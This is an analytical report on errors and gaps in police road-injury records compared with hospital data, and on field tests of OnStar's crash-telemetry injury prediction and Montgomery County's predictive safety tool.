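In Burdett and colleagues' data, officers missed 41% of serious injuries, coding 5,250 of the 12,922 as B, C or O. Burdett and colleagues report that officers underestimated 3.5% of injuries. That figure is much lower because it is the share of all B, C and O codes that officers gave to serious injuries, and those codes are very common.

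The missed injuries were mostly to the head, chest and legs, and damage inside the head or chest is hard to see. Officers most often overrated injuries to the legs and the face, where even a shallow cut can bleed heavily. Officers are not to blame for every mismatch, because a broken arm or leg now meets the official definition of an A, but some fractures score below 3 on the hospital scale, which measures the threat to life.

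Wisconsin adopted that definition in 2017, with a list of example injuries and over 1,000 hours of sessions for police trainers. That year, 37.5% of A injuries were medically serious, hardly more than before, while the share of serious injuries that officers missed fell to 31%. *Evaluation of Law Enforcement Agency Injury Severity Assessments* (Burdett, Bill and Noyce, 2022) used data up to 2019, a longer test than one year, and found no significant effect of the new definition, either immediately or over time.

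In British Columbia, police and hospital data both define a serious injury as one that needs a hospital admission, so the two can be compared directly. Branion-Calles, Godfreyson and colleagues linked police, insurance and hospital records there for 2015 to 2019 in *Underreporting and selection bias of serious road traffic injuries*. Only half of the 5,976 drivers whom police recorded as seriously injured had a matching admission. Officers evidently find it hard to tell who will need to be admitted.

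### Scoring a perfect model against faulty codes

A model that identified every medically serious injury among the 171,500 people in the Wisconsin table, with no false alarms, would flag 12,922 people. A developer who tested it against the A codes would find that only 7,672 of those people had one, a precision of 59%. The model would also seem to have missed 13,656 of the 21,328 A injuries, for a recall of 36% and an F1 score of 0.45. Its accuracy would be 89.0%, only slightly above the 87.6% for a model that never flags anyone.

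A model that copied the officers' codes exactly would score 100% on every measure in the same test, but it would miss 41% of the serious injuries, and 64% of its flags would be wrong. Even a rough copy with an F1 of 0.70 would outscore a model that is always right about the injuries, which would score 0.45. Models can therefore score above 0.45 against police codes, but any higher score has to come partly from predicting officers' mistakes.

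Models can learn these mistakes because the mistakes follow patterns, whereas random errors would only lower every model's score. Burdett and colleagues compared 520 Wisconsin police agencies and found that the share of A codes that were too high ranged from 45% to 90%. At those extremes, 100 A codes would mean 55 serious injuries in one place and 10 in another. Some of the spread is probably due to chance in small agencies, but a model given the county can still learn such local habits, and doing so will raise its score on a random test set.

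These figures cover only people whose police and hospital records the researchers could link. They leave out anyone with an A code who never went to hospital, and everyone whose crash the police never recorded.

### Injuries missing from police records

A wrong code at least leaves a crash in the data. In British Columbia, many people in hospital after a collision with a motor vehicle had no matching police report at all:

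| Road user | Admitted to hospital | Matched to a police report | Matched to an insurance claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 4,850 | 61% | 72% |
| Cyclist | 751 | 46% | 69% |
| Pedestrian | 2,305 | 48% | 72% |

The shares of hospitalised cyclists and pedestrians matched to police records are probably too low. The police data also contained 155 serious injuries to cyclists and 625 to pedestrians with too little personal information to link to anyone. If all of these people were among the hospital patients, the shares would rise to 66% for cyclists and 75% for pedestrians. Every driver's record had enough information, so the 39% of hospitalised drivers without a match is harder to attribute to missing information.

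The British Columbia study leaves out cyclists who fell without hitting a motor vehicle, the group most often missing from police records. The Department for Transport's *Linking police and health data on road collisions* (2025) matched police records in South West England to patients of helicopter and rapid-response medical teams, who attend the more serious incidents. Of 762 patients whose crashes police should probably have recorded, 48% had a matching report. For cyclists, the share was 59% if another vehicle or a pedestrian was involved and 5% if not. The department estimated that 5 to 10% of the unmatched patients did have a police record, and an update in November 2025 improved the linkage rate. Missed matches could explain the whole gap between 59% and 5% only if police had recorded more than half of the unmatched cyclists' falls.

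People rarely call the police when a cyclist falls, according to the European Transport Safety Council's article on Belgium, *Hospital data reveals four times more serious road injuries than police records* (2026). Belgian police recorded 3,270 serious injuries in 2023, while hospitals admitted 14,343 road casualties, of whom 3,348 had an injury of MAIS 3 or more. The police count is close to the MAIS 3 or more count, but the two cover different people. Bouwen (2026), in *Cyclist serious injuries*, gives the police definition as at least 24 hours in hospital. This definition includes many milder injuries, and the police count omits most of the cyclists. In hospital data for 2024, cyclists made up 49% of the seriously injured, up from 37% in 2016, according to newmobility.news' *Vias* (2026).

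Missing records can distort trends too. According to The Brussels Times' *Severely injured traffic victims 'seriously underestimated', report finds*, serious injuries in Belgian police data fell by 44% between 2005 and 2019, while hospital admissions fell by 21%. A model trained on the police data would project road safety improving about twice as fast as hospital admissions suggest.

Police coverage of crashes can be far worse in poorer countries, where developers hope to use models trained elsewhere. In *Completeness of police reporting of traffic crashes in Nepal*, researchers had local people record crashes and compared their reports with police records. The two sources together contained 117 crashes, and the police had recorded 23 of them.

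Some groups of people are more likely than others to be missing from police and insurance data. In British Columbia, Branion-Calles and colleagues studied which people admitted to hospital appeared in neither source. After adjustment for age, sex and area, the odds of being missing from both were 2.5 times as high for drivers who had recently received income assistance as for other drivers. The corresponding ratio was 2.2 for cyclists and 3.1 for pedestrians. Drivers in the province's Northern health region had 4.7 times the odds of those in the Fraser region, near Vancouver.

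### From a missing record to a smaller budget

Suppose that over five years, collisions at a junction seriously injure 20 car occupants, and falls on tram tracks seriously injure 20 cyclists on another street. In the English data, the police recorded 57% of the car occupants hurt in multi-vehicle crashes and 5% of the cyclists hurt in single-vehicle ones. At those rates, they would record about 11 of the people hurt at the junction and one of the cyclists hurt on the street.

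A safety performance function doesn't correct this underreporting, because analysts fit it to police counts from similar streets, which also omit this kind of fall. If the function predicts one injury for the street and the police recorded one, the empirical Bayes average is also one. Rescaling the function to local counts only builds the local reporting rate into the forecast.

Suppose an engineer then considers a treatment for each site that would prevent 30% of its injuries. Each treatment would actually prevent six injuries, but an estimate based on recorded injuries would be 3.3 for the junction scheme and 0.3 for the tram-track scheme. If both cost the same, the junction scheme would look 11 times as cost-effective and would get the funding.

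This is a calculation, not an audit of a real budget. Burdett and colleagues also say that errors in severity codes can affect how agencies allocate funds, but they don't say by how much. The results for people on income assistance in British Columbia are less directly connected to spending decisions, because they describe who is missing from the records, not where those people crashed.

Severity models can overestimate how serious crashes are, because police records tend to miss minor injuries more often than serious ones. For example, if 100 cyclists crash and 10 are badly hurt, and police record 60% of the serious cases but 20% of the others, the data will contain 6 serious crashes and 18 others. A model trained on these data would give a cyclist's crash a 25% chance of being serious, when the true figure is 10%. The missing records also make a street look safer than it is, because they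 lower its crash count.

### Britain's change of recording method

British police recorded more serious injuries in the 2010s partly because forces changed their forms. Officers used to judge whether an injury was "serious" or "slight". In the newer injury-based systems, they pick injuries from a list of 20 entries, and software derives the severity from the worst one. For example, a broken hand is always classed as serious and whiplash as slight.

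About half of English forces had switched to the new form by 2016. The Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain* reports that early analysis estimated the switch added 5 to 15% to the national total of serious injuries. By comparison, the notable rise in the number of people killed or seriously injured in 2025 was 4%, according to the research company TRL (2026). The effect differed between forces. Recorded serious injuries rose markedly in London's Metropolitan Police area but stayed fairly stable in Durham, where staff had already been checking each casualty's severity against the injury.

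To make the years comparable, the Office for National Statistics built a logistic regression, a kind of severity model, in which the trend can differ between police forces. For each person recorded under the old system, it estimates the probability that an injury-based system would have classed the injury as serious. The adjusted total of serious injuries is the sum of these probabilities. If officers classed 180 of 1,000 people as seriously injured, and the model gives the 1,000 an average probability of 22%, the adjusted total is 220.

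The statistics regulator accredited the adjusted figures in 2024. But nobody can check them directly for old crashes, because officers did not record lists of injuries at the time. The estimates also change when more police forces switch to recording these lists. When Northamptonshire switched, its data changed the model so much, for reasons still unclear, that the department treated the force as if it had not switched. Wales, which began publishing adjusted figures in July 2026, tested one model using data from all of Great Britain and another using only Welsh data. The Welsh Government's *Chief statistician's update* (2026) reports that the Welsh-only model consistently gave a higher number of serious casualties. The statisticians chose the British model, mainly because the Welsh one relied on about two years of data from a largely rural force.

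Revisions like these can change official targets. National Highways, which runs England's main roads, had to halve deaths and serious injuries from their 2005–2009 average. According to Highways Magazine, the severity adjustment lowered that average from 3,100 to 2,999. The company missed the target on either baseline, as the 1,875 people killed or seriously injured in 2025 were 37.5% below the new average and 39.5% below the old one.

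The switch means that two identical crashes can have different labels in British data. A model trained on a force's old records and tested on its new ones will seem to predict too few serious injuries, even if the force's roads haven't changed. In *Reported road casualties in Great Britain*, the department publishes the probability of serious injury for each non-fatal casualty back to 2004, so a developer can count a person with a 30% probability as 0.3 of a serious injury in training. Testing against the same probabilities would be a mistake, because they also come from a model, and a high score could just mean that the two models give similar results. Records from forces that use the injury list are a better test, although the officers who choose from the list aren't doctors.

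### Remedies and their costs

Linking police and hospital records is the most direct remedy, but the two seldom share an identity number. The Department for Transport's *Linking STATS19 and TARN* (2022) describes the usual method for matching records without one, using about 35,800 trauma patients in England and Wales and the national police data. For each feature, analysts divide the probability that two records of the same person agree by the probability that two unrelated records do. Records of the same person agree on sex 99.4% of the time, but 60% of casualties are male, so a match is only 1.7 times as likely when both records are male. Location is stronger evidence. It agrees to within two miles in 96.6% of true matches, and if that happened by chance in 0.2% of unrelated pairs, agreement would make a match about 480 times as likely. The analysts add the logarithms of these ratios and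 accept pairs whose total exceeds a threshold.

Only 45% of the trauma records had a usable postcode for the incident. The department linked 62% of those records, compared with 43% overall, so some unlinked patients may still be in the police data. In a test on 945 pairs that analysts believed to be true matches, the method linked 94% of the pairs with a location and made one false link. Without a location, it linked 77%, and about 6% of the links were false. A false link introduces a new label error by assigning somebody else's injuries to a crash.

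Linkage also takes time and permission. A 2025 study by Branion-Calles and colleagues covered crashes only up to 2019, and Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation describes technical, legal and cultural barriers to linking the data. Hospital records in British Columbia also don't include the crash location, so an engineer can't use them to choose between junctions when the patient has no police or insurance record. Ambulance dispatch records might supply the location.

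A cheaper option is to link only the test set to hospital records. With 100 medically serious injuries, an agency could estimate a model's recall to within about 10 percentage points. At Wisconsin's rate of 7.5%, that would take roughly 1,300 linked people. The test should use hospital outcomes throughout, because evaluations that mix hospital and police outcomes, such as the one for the in-car emergency service OnStar, are harder to interpret.

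Some countries have moved their official statistics to a medical scale. The Netherlands uses police and hospital registers together to estimate how many people are admitted with an injury of MAIS 3 or more. SWOV's *Serious road injuries in the Netherlands* reports that 71% of them are cyclists. Belgium converts its ordinary diagnosis codes with a standard table, so its hospitals don't need to grade each injury by hand. But a scale based on the threat to life can undervalue a shattered ankle that leaves someone permanently unable to work, which is one reason SWOV also estimates years lived with disability. For comparisons with police codes, Burdett and colleagues propose a threshold of 9 on the Injury Severity Score, which a single grade 3 injury is enough to reach.

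Agencies with no hospital data can still run a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating a calculation under different assumptions to see whether the decision changes. Suppose one junction has 12 A injuries and 10 B injuries, and another has 10 A and 50 B. The first ranks worse if only A injuries are counted. But if 36% of A injuries and 6.2% of B injuries are medically serious, as in the Wisconsin data, the expected numbers of serious injuries are 4.9 and 6.7, and the second ranks worse. Wisconsin's shares may be wrong for another state, and they come from people with hospital records, so they probably overstate the chance that a typical B injury is serious. If the share for A injuries stays at 36%, the second junction still ranks worse as long as more than about 1.8% of B injuries are serious.

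## Field tests of injury prediction in emergency response

Some cars automatically call for help after a crash and send data that a model can use to estimate whether anyone inside is severely hurt. Researchers have tested the models behind General Motors' OnStar service on real customers' crashes, checking the predictions against hospital records for many of the people involved. The models use only information that a dispatcher could have before an ambulance leaves, so the inputs can't reflect what the crew found. The weakness of these tests is that they included few severely injured people, 11 in the first field trial and 24 in the latest.

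### What the car sends

*Recommendations from the Expert Panel* (2008), a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes how advanced automatic collision notification works. When sensors detect a crash, or an airbag or seat-belt pretensioner fires, the car makes a wireless call to a private call centre such as OnStar's, sends its location and opens a voice line to the people inside. Under the report's protocol, it also sends the change in velocity during the impact (delta-V), the direction of the main force, whether seat belts were in use, whether there was more than one impact, and the type of vehicle. The car sends this message only after a crash, unlike the everyday driving data that some carmakers have sold.

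Delta-V is the change in a vehicle's velocity during a crash, not its travelling speed. A car that hits a wall at 30 mph and stops has a delta-V of about 30 mph, while one that scrapes a barrier at 60 mph and carries on at 55 mph has a delta-V of about 5 mph.

The call centre runs a model on these data. If the probability of severe injury is 20% or higher, an adviser asks the occupants about their ages and injuries, how many people need help and how many vehicles crashed. The estimate falls if someone under 55 answers clearly and reports no injury, but stays at 20% or higher if nobody answers. If the risk still looks high, the adviser tells the local 911 centre, which decides what to send under its own rules. Stewart Wang, whose University of Michigan team developed OnStar's model, says in HMP Global Learning Network's *Advanced Automatic Crash Notification* that ambulance crews need only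 a simple indication of high risk, not all the data behind it.

### From delta-V to a probability

Wang, Kohoyda-Inglis and colleagues, in *Second Generation AACN Injury Severity Prediction Algorithm* (2017), give the weights of the second OnStar model. It is a logistic regression that estimates the chance that at least one person in the vehicle has an Injury Severity Score (ISS) of 15 or more. Each weight multiplies the odds of that outcome:

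| Change in the crash | Weight | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-V doubles | 4.040 × ln 2 = 2.80 | 16 |
| All occupants belted | −1.472 | 0.23 |
| At least one occupant aged 55 or over | 1.179 | 3.3 |
| More than one impact | 0.458 | 1.6 |
| At least one female occupant | 0.231 | 1.3 |

The model represents the effect of impact direction as a smooth curve around the car. Compared with a head-on impact, one from the driver's side multiplies the odds by about 12 and one from the passenger's side by about 4, while one from behind roughly halves them. If someone is sitting on the right, a second curve multiplies the odds by up to 3.8 for impacts from that side.

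Suppose the model predicts a 3% risk for a belted 40-year-old man, alone in his car, after a head-on impact with a delta-V of 30 mph. The 3% is invented, but the multipliers used below are the model's. At 40 mph, his risk would be 9%. If the 30 mph impact had come from the driver's side, his risk would be 27%, enough for an alert. An unbelted 60-year-old man in the original head-on crash would have a risk of about 30%, but the call centre would learn his age only if he or somebody else answered.

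The odds rise with roughly the fourth power of delta-V, so a reading that is 10% too high raises them by 47%. That turns a 15% risk into 21% and triggers an alert. Developers fit these models to delta-V values that investigators estimated after the crash, but cars in the field send the values they recorded. A model trained on one kind of delta-V flags somewhat different crashes from a model trained on the other.

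### Where the 20% threshold came from

The 20% threshold began as a rule for deciding which criteria a panel should discuss. In 2005 and 2006, a national panel of 37 experts revised the criteria that US ambulance crews use to decide whether a patient needs a trauma centre, a process called field triage. According to CDC's 2009 account, the panel considered adding a criterion based on the type of crash if at least 20% of the people who met it had an ISS above 15, major surgery or a stay in intensive care. It considered removing an existing criterion if the share was below 10%. The panel added vehicle data "consistent with a high risk of injury" to the criteria but did not specify which data or what values.

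A second CDC panel, which met three times in 2007 and 2008, filled that gap by recommending an alert whenever the data implied a risk of 20% or more for an individual. The first panel had also used 20%, but as a precision, which is an average over everyone who met a criterion. Because the second panel made 20% the minimum risk for each alert, the precision of the alerts should be above 20% if the probabilities are calibrated.

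A 20% threshold minimises expected harm if missing a severe injury is four times as bad as a false alarm. CDC's account doesn't derive the figure from such a ratio. It says trauma systems often accept more false alarms to reduce under-triage, because a missed patient may die. Many doctors might therefore choose a ratio well above four.

OnStar and the General Motors Foundation supported the 2008 report. Its panel included Wang, his colleague Carla Kohoyda-Inglis, and staff from General Motors, OnStar, BMW and ATX, another call-centre company. Trauma surgeons, ambulance directors and federal officials also served on it. The panel recommended pilot studies because nobody had yet used such data in clinical decisions.

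### Tests on national crash investigations

Developers built the first OnStar model from a national sample of crashes between 1999 and 2008, for which investigators had recorded the physics of each crash and the occupants' injuries. Wang and colleagues report that, at the 20% threshold, the model had a recall of 40% on these data and raised false alarms for 2% of the other cases.

Researchers at the University of Washington built a model that needs no answers from the occupants, because 12% of calls from notification providers go unanswered. Its recall was 40% and its precision 21%. Among people whose vital signs and visible injuries would not already have sent them to a trauma centre, recall fell to 32% and precision to 10%. The second pair of figures is a better guide to what a prediction could add once a crew has arrived, since the other people would go to a trauma centre anyway. All these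 figures depended partly on details that the car does not transmit, such as how far the cabin had caved in.

Ejima, Goto and colleagues (2022) fitted a model for Subaru vehicles to national investigations from 1999 to 2015 and tested it on a newer national sample from 2017 to 2019 in *Injury Severity Prediction Algorithm Based on Select Vehicle Category for Advanced Automatic Collision Notification*. The version that accounts for a front passenger had an area under the ROC curve of 0.862 in cross-validation and 0.828 on the newer crashes. Without the passenger, the figures were 0.854 and 0.817. The model still ranked crashes fairly well in later years, but these figures don't show how many alerts at the 20% threshold would be right.

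### The first field trial and its 11 severe injuries

In the first OnStar trial, published in 2015, researchers traced 924 people in 836 crashes in Michigan. They calculated each prediction from the data the car sent and compared it with medical records. They assumed that anyone not taken for medical evaluation had no severe injury. They excluded another 184 people because records were missing or the car had rolled over.

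The model found 7 of the 11 severely injured people, a recall of 64%. Without data on age and sex, it found 5. Wang and colleagues describe the 64% recall as better than the 40% from the national data and suggest that the cars' more accurate measurements and newer designs may explain the difference. Chance could also explain it, since 7 out of 11 is compatible with a true recall from 35% to 85%.

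The trial suggested that the model underestimated injury risk in impacts from the right when someone was sitting on that side. Wang and colleagues therefore added the passenger curve and replaced four crash directions with a continuous angle. They fitted the second version to national data up to 2013 and tested it on the same 924 people. It found 8 of the 11 severe cases, one more than the first version, with 61 false alarms instead of 55. They call this a significant improvement in recall, but the gain is only one person, and they had redesigned the model after studying the same cases they tested it on.

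### Comparisons with ambulance crews

*Crash Telemetry-Based Injury Severity Prediction is Equivalent to or Out-Performs Field Protocols* (2019) uses the same 924 people to compare the second version of the model with the criteria that crews apply at the scene. The model's recall was 73% (95% interval 41% to 91%), compared with 56 to 66% for the crews' criteria in earlier studies. The paper concludes that the model is more sensitive, but the model's 95% interval contains the whole range for the crews. It also concludes that the model raises fewer false alarms, flagging 7% of people without severe injuries compared with 12 to 25% for the crews' criteria. That difference is harder to attribute to chance, but the crews' figures come from patients in other studies, who may have been in worse crashes.

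The result also depends on which studies are used to measure the crews' performance. CDC's 2011 revision of the triage guideline cites a study of 89,441 injured patients, 5,720 of whom had an ISS above 15. Vital signs and visible injuries, the guideline's first two steps, identified 45.5% of these severe cases. Adding the type of crash or fall raised this to 70.8%, and adding age, medical conditions and the crew's own judgment raised it to 87.5%. False alarms rose from 14% to 37% of the patients without severe injuries. The model's 73% is therefore well above the figure for the first two steps but below the figure for all four. This comparison is not direct either, because the study included people hurt in falls and other incidents.

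A crew can apply its criteria only after it reaches the patient, but the prediction is available before anyone sets out. A 911 centre could use it to send a better-equipped ambulance at once or start a helicopter towards a remote road, so even a model with lower recall than the crew could be useful. To measure its value, researchers would need to apply the model and the crew's criteria to the same crashes and count the severely injured people whom the model identified first or the crew would have missed.

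### The 2023 assessment

*Field Assessment of GM/OnStar Occupant-Based Injury Severity Prediction* (Owen, Wang and Zhang, 2023) tested newer models that OnStar introduced in 2020, which give a separate injury probability for each seat. The crashes took place in Michigan between June 2014 and June 2021, so most of the predictions must have been calculated afterwards. About a third of the people had hospital records. For the rest, Owen and colleagues used the police codes K and A as a stand-in for severe injury.

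| Person and source of outcome | People | Severe | Severe and flagged | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, hospital record | 543 | 9 | 6 | 57 | 67% | 10% |
| Front passenger, hospital record | 112 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 50% | 7% |
| Driver, police code | 969 | 11 | 5 | 23 | 45% | 18% |
| Front passenger, police code | 132 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 100% | 29% |
| All | 1,756 | 24 | 14 | 98 | 58% | 13% |

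The drivers with hospital records give the clearest result. The model flagged six of the nine who were severely injured. To see how little nine cases can show, consider which values of the true recall, r, would make six out of nine unsurprising. The usual 95% interval contains every r for which

|6/9 − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/9)

The interval for the share of severe injuries the model identifies runs from about 35% to 88%, so the model may miss as few as one in eight or as many as nearly two in three. At this injury rate, a study would need hospital records for roughly 5,100 drivers to narrow the interval to about 10 percentage points either side of the estimate.

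The three missed drivers were unusual cases. The first, aged 60, had other illnesses and apparently had a medical emergency before the crash. The model predicted a risk of 0.4%, and the driver's ISS was 29. A falling object came through the windscreen and struck the second, a belted driver aged 42. The predicted risk was 0.5%, and the ISS was 19. The third, aged 86, also apparently had a medical emergency, and died with an ISS of 17. The predicted risk was 19.4%, just under the threshold.

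Owen and colleagues reasonably attribute these misses to factors outside the model's scope, since delta-V doesn't indicate a heart attack or a flying object. But all three people needed urgent care, so an ambulance service should count them when estimating how many severe injuries the alerts will miss. The voice call may be the best chance of identifying such people, provided the adviser treats silence or confused answers as a warning even when the predicted risk is low.

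The figures also leave out rollovers, for which the model makes no prediction. CDC's 2011 guideline cites 2004 federal data in which rollovers were 2.4% of crashes but accounted for a third of occupant deaths. Recall across all crashes could therefore be well below 67%. Rear-seat passengers are also excluded, because fewer than five had severe injuries.

### Too many alerts for a 20% risk

The model flagged 63 drivers who had hospital records, and six of them were severely injured, a precision of 9.5%. Each of the 63 had a predicted risk of at least 20%, so if the predictions were calibrated, we would expect about 13 severe injuries or more. If every driver's true risk had been exactly 20%, the chance of six or fewer severe injuries would have been only about 2%. The model probably overestimates risk for these cars. Wang and colleagues had already noticed fewer severe injuries than expected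 in the first trial's crashes, and suggested that newer cars protect people better than the older ones in the national data. Refitting the model to recent crashes, or just lowering its intercept, might correct much of the overestimate.

Owen and colleagues judge the model by a different measure, the positive likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-alarm rate. For these drivers it is 66.7% / 10.7%, or about 6. It shows how much an alert raises the odds of severe injury:

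odds after an alert = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before an alert, the odds were 9 to 534, or 0.017. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 6.25 gives odds of 0.105, which is the same 9.5% probability as before. Both measures are correct, but a likelihood ratio of 6 sounds much more impressive than one correct alert in ten.

*National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) used to require 20% precision for a criterion to qualify, but now requires a likelihood ratio of at least 2, because precision changes with how common severe injury is and so is hard to compare between studies. That is a good reason for the change, but among these drivers a ratio of 2 would give a precision of only about 3%, and reaching 20% would take a ratio of nearly 15. When severe injuries are rare, a criterion can now pass easily even if most of its alarms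 are false.

The likelihood ratio for all 1,756 people is 10, but this figure relies heavily on police codes. Of the six drivers in the police-coded group whom the model seemed to miss, four did not travel by ambulance, so some of them may not have been badly hurt.

Owen and colleagues also ran the older model, which gives one prediction for the whole vehicle, on 1,553 of the vehicles. It identified 12 of the 25 that contained a severely injured person and raised 50 false alarms. The new models identified 14 of 24 severely injured people and raised 98 false alarms. The apparent rise in recall from 48% to 58% could easily be chance, and the first figure is a share of vehicles while the second is a share of people. The more certain advantage of the new models is that the crew can use their predictions to decide which seat to check first.

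### Lowering the threshold to 5%

Owen and colleagues then lowered the threshold in steps for all the front-seat occupants, with and without hospital records. At 5%, the model missed five severe cases instead of 10, but false alarms rose from 100 to 379. (The results by seat add up to 98 false alarms at the original threshold, not 100.)

The lower threshold flagged 284 more people, of whom five (1.8%) were severely injured, so it added about 56 false alarms for each additional severe case. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 56 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 19 times if the probabilities were calibrated. This gap is another sign that the predicted risks are too high. Each of the 284 people had a predicted risk between 5% and 20%, so at least 14 of them should have been severely injured. Many of these outcomes came from police codes, which could explain part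 of the shortfall.

Trauma systems aim to miss no more than 5% of seriously injured patients and to send no more than 35% of the others to trauma centres unnecessarily, according to Newgard and colleagues. At the 20% threshold, the model missed 42% of severe cases and flagged 6% of the other people. At the 5% threshold, it missed 21% and flagged 22%. Both miss rates exceed the 5% target, although crews can still catch some of the people the model misses. OnStar's current threshold produces fewer false alarms than the 35% target allows.

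Whether a service can tolerate false alarms depends on how it responds to an alert. A phone call to warn a trauma team takes little time. In an example from CDC, an ambulance takes a patient with minor injuries to a trauma centre 30 miles away instead of a hospital 5 miles away, and is then unavailable to anyone else for much longer. A service could use two thresholds, so that a risk of 5% prompts the adviser to ask more questions and a higher risk changes which ambulance goes.

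Some dispatch models produce far more false alarms. *A predictive ambulance dispatch algorithm to the scene of a motor vehicle crash* (2022) describes a decision tree based on one to ten questions that a dispatcher asks a caller at the scene, such as whether anyone is trapped or aged 75 or over. The tree missed only 2.7% of the crashes that needed an ambulance with lights and sirens, but it would have sent one to 84.8% of those that didn't. It predicts the need for an urgent response rather than an ISS of 15 or more, so its figures aren't directly comparable with OnStar's.

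### Effects on response times and survival

Ambulance services have adopted these predictions before there is evidence that they improve care. In 2015, Indian River County Fire Rescue in Florida added them to its rules for choosing a hospital, according to Automotive Fleet. Idaho EMS's *TSE Field Trauma Triage Guidelines* (2026) list vehicle data consistent with severe injury alongside ejection and a death in the same car. The national guideline classes such data as a sign of moderate risk, which means crews should preferably take the patient to a trauma centre, but not necessarily one of the highest level. Newgard and colleagues found five recent studies in which crash algorithms predicted injury well, with likelihood ratios from 4.7 to 22.2, but said that studies of the algorithms' real-time use in field triage "are lacking".

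Owen and colleagues agree that the effect on response times and outcomes still needs measuring, and say that the necessary data are not available in the United States. The Michigan tests compared predictions with injuries, but did not compare patients whose crews received an alert with similar patients whose crews received no alert.

The case for a benefit rests on two claims: that severely injured patients do better in top-level trauma centres, and that alerts could get more of them there sooner. There is good evidence for the first. In a large American study that CDC cites, 10.4% of severely injured patients treated at such centres died within a year, compared with 13.8% at other large hospitals, after adjustment for differences between patients. The second claim has not been tested, and an alert does not change where a patient goes if the crew would have chosen the trauma centre anyway.

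A trial would have to be very large to detect an effect on survival. If alerts sent every severely injured person to a top-level trauma centre instead of an ordinary hospital, and deaths fell from 13.8% to 10.4%, it would need about 1,440 severely injured people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the injury rate among drivers with hospital records in Owen and colleagues' study, that means about 174,000 drivers. Crews already take many of these people to trauma centres, so the real effect would be smaller and the trial would have to be larger still. Response times would be easier to study because every crash provides a measurement.

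General Motors and the model's developers have also done most of the testing. Owen works for the company, Wang and Zhang helped to develop the earlier model, and five of the ten people who wrote the 2017 paper worked for General Motors or OnStar. The researchers published the counts of hits and misses, so others can recalculate the precision and see the wide intervals. But they also chose the cases, the outcome and the comparisons. A test by an ambulance service or a university with no part in the model would be more convincing, especially if the testers fixed the threshold and the analysis beforehand.

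Most cars in Europe don't yet send the data that a field test of injury prediction would need. New car models in the EU have had to include eCall, an automatic emergency call, since 2018, but *Interobserver variability in preclinical assessment of collision variables following traffic accidents* (2024) notes that eCall sends no medical information and nothing about the occupants. The German team behind that paper is developing an injury-prediction tool. In an offline test at several centres, rescuers for now enter the seat, belt use, direction of impact and other details by hand. Japan already uses an injury-prediction algorithm in its notification service, D-Call Net.

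German researchers have also begun to link crash and eCall data to a national register of trauma patients. In one case from *Prospective observation and merging of motor vehicle accident data with patient treatment data* (2025), the badly hurt person was not in the car that sent the eCall, a problem that better sensors in that car would not solve. The eCall was sent at 1:04 p.m., emergency services dispatched an ambulance at 1:08, and the first ambulance arrived around 1:15. The man in the car that sent the eCall had a bruised shoulder and slight memory loss, so a correct prediction for that car would have been "low risk". A 68-year-old woman in another car, which had no eCall, had broken ribs and a bruised lung and spent four days in intensive care. Her ISS was 13, so even a perfect prediction for her own car would not have classed her injuries as severe.

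Linked records make much larger evaluations possible. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) used data on 281,268 injured patients to study a change in Ontario's triage guideline. Under-triage fell by 15.2% when the new guideline came in, then rose by 2.4% a year for the next five years. An evaluation of crash alerts that stopped after a few months could miss a similar rise.

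A service that already receives alerts could test them without withholding any. It could pass on a random half of the predictions between 5% and 20%, which currently trigger no alert, and compare how soon severely injured people in the two groups reached a trauma centre. It could also measure the extra ambulance hours used at the lower threshold, which can't be determined from the Michigan records.

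## What road agencies' pilots and deployments show

Each prediction in the OnStar trials could be checked against the injuries of the people in that crash. Road agencies act before a crash, by rebuilding a junction or parking a patrol car, so a deployment has worked only if fewer people are badly hurt afterwards than would have been without it. Montgomery County in Maryland has published a detailed account of how it built a predictive tool, and Florida's Department of Transportation paid for an independent test of a commercial one, but neither has shown an effect on injuries.

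### How Montgomery County built its tool

Montgomery County, next to Washington, D.C., has a Vision Zero goal of eliminating traffic deaths and severe injuries by 2030. It had sometimes improved a site only after somebody died there, so its planners wanted to find dangerous sites earlier. In January 2020, staff of the Montgomery County Planning Board (2020) recommended putting $125,000 towards a predictive tool and finishing it within a year. Montgomery Planning worked with the University of North Carolina and a consulting firm, and published its *Predictive Safety Analysis Final Report* (2022) in October 2022.

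The planners assembled data on more than 16,000 junctions and 30,000 road segments, leaving out interstates and private streets. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Safe System Case Study* (July 2026) counts 170 variables for segments and 282 for junctions, ranging from speed limits and crosswalks to nearby liquor stores and household income. The coordinates in the crash records often showed where an officer had filed the report rather than where the crash had happened, so the planners first wrote software that moved each crash to the place named in its description.

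The gap in traffic data was bigger. The county had only about 600 short counts of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, each lasting from two hours to a week. The planners used models fitted to these counts to estimate daily traffic on every street. Any errors in those estimates carry over into the crash predictions.

Montgomery Planning used a random forest to select the variables statistically related to each of six types of crash, generally about 20% of the variables. It then fitted a safety performance function to those variables for each type. Machine learning therefore only shortened the list of variables, and the predictions come from readable equations. In the equation for pedestrians hit at junctions after dark, a traffic signal has a coefficient of 1.0537, which multiplies the predicted crashes by e^1.0537, or 2.9. Montgomery Planning says this is no reason for the county to avoid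 installing signals, since engineers usually put them where traffic is heavy.

Several equations also include income. If the share of nearby households earning over $100,000 rises from 64% to 80%, the predicted number of pedestrian crashes on a road segment falls by 40%. The planners think such variables probably stand in for road features they couldn't measure. If so, rebuilding a street in a poor neighbourhood wouldn't change the part of its predicted risk that comes from residents' incomes.

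Finally, the planners combined each prediction with the site's own crash history by empirical Bayes and ranked the sites by the result. The "200 sites" in descriptions of the tool are six separate lists of 200, one for each type of crash:

| Crash type | Crashes, 2015–2019 | Share killing or severely injuring someone | Expected crashes a year | Share of these at the top 200 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
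| Pedestrian at junction, after dark | 496 | 17% | 106 | 47% |
| Pedestrian on road segment, vehicle going straight | 418 | 25% | 83 | 23% |
| Bicycle at junction | 456 | 10% | 86 | 25% |
| Left turn at junction | 4,647 | 4% | 734 | 46% |
| Vehicles going straight, at junction | 6,680 | 3% | 875 | 48% |
| Single vehicle on road segment | 3,989 | 5% | 787 | 27% |
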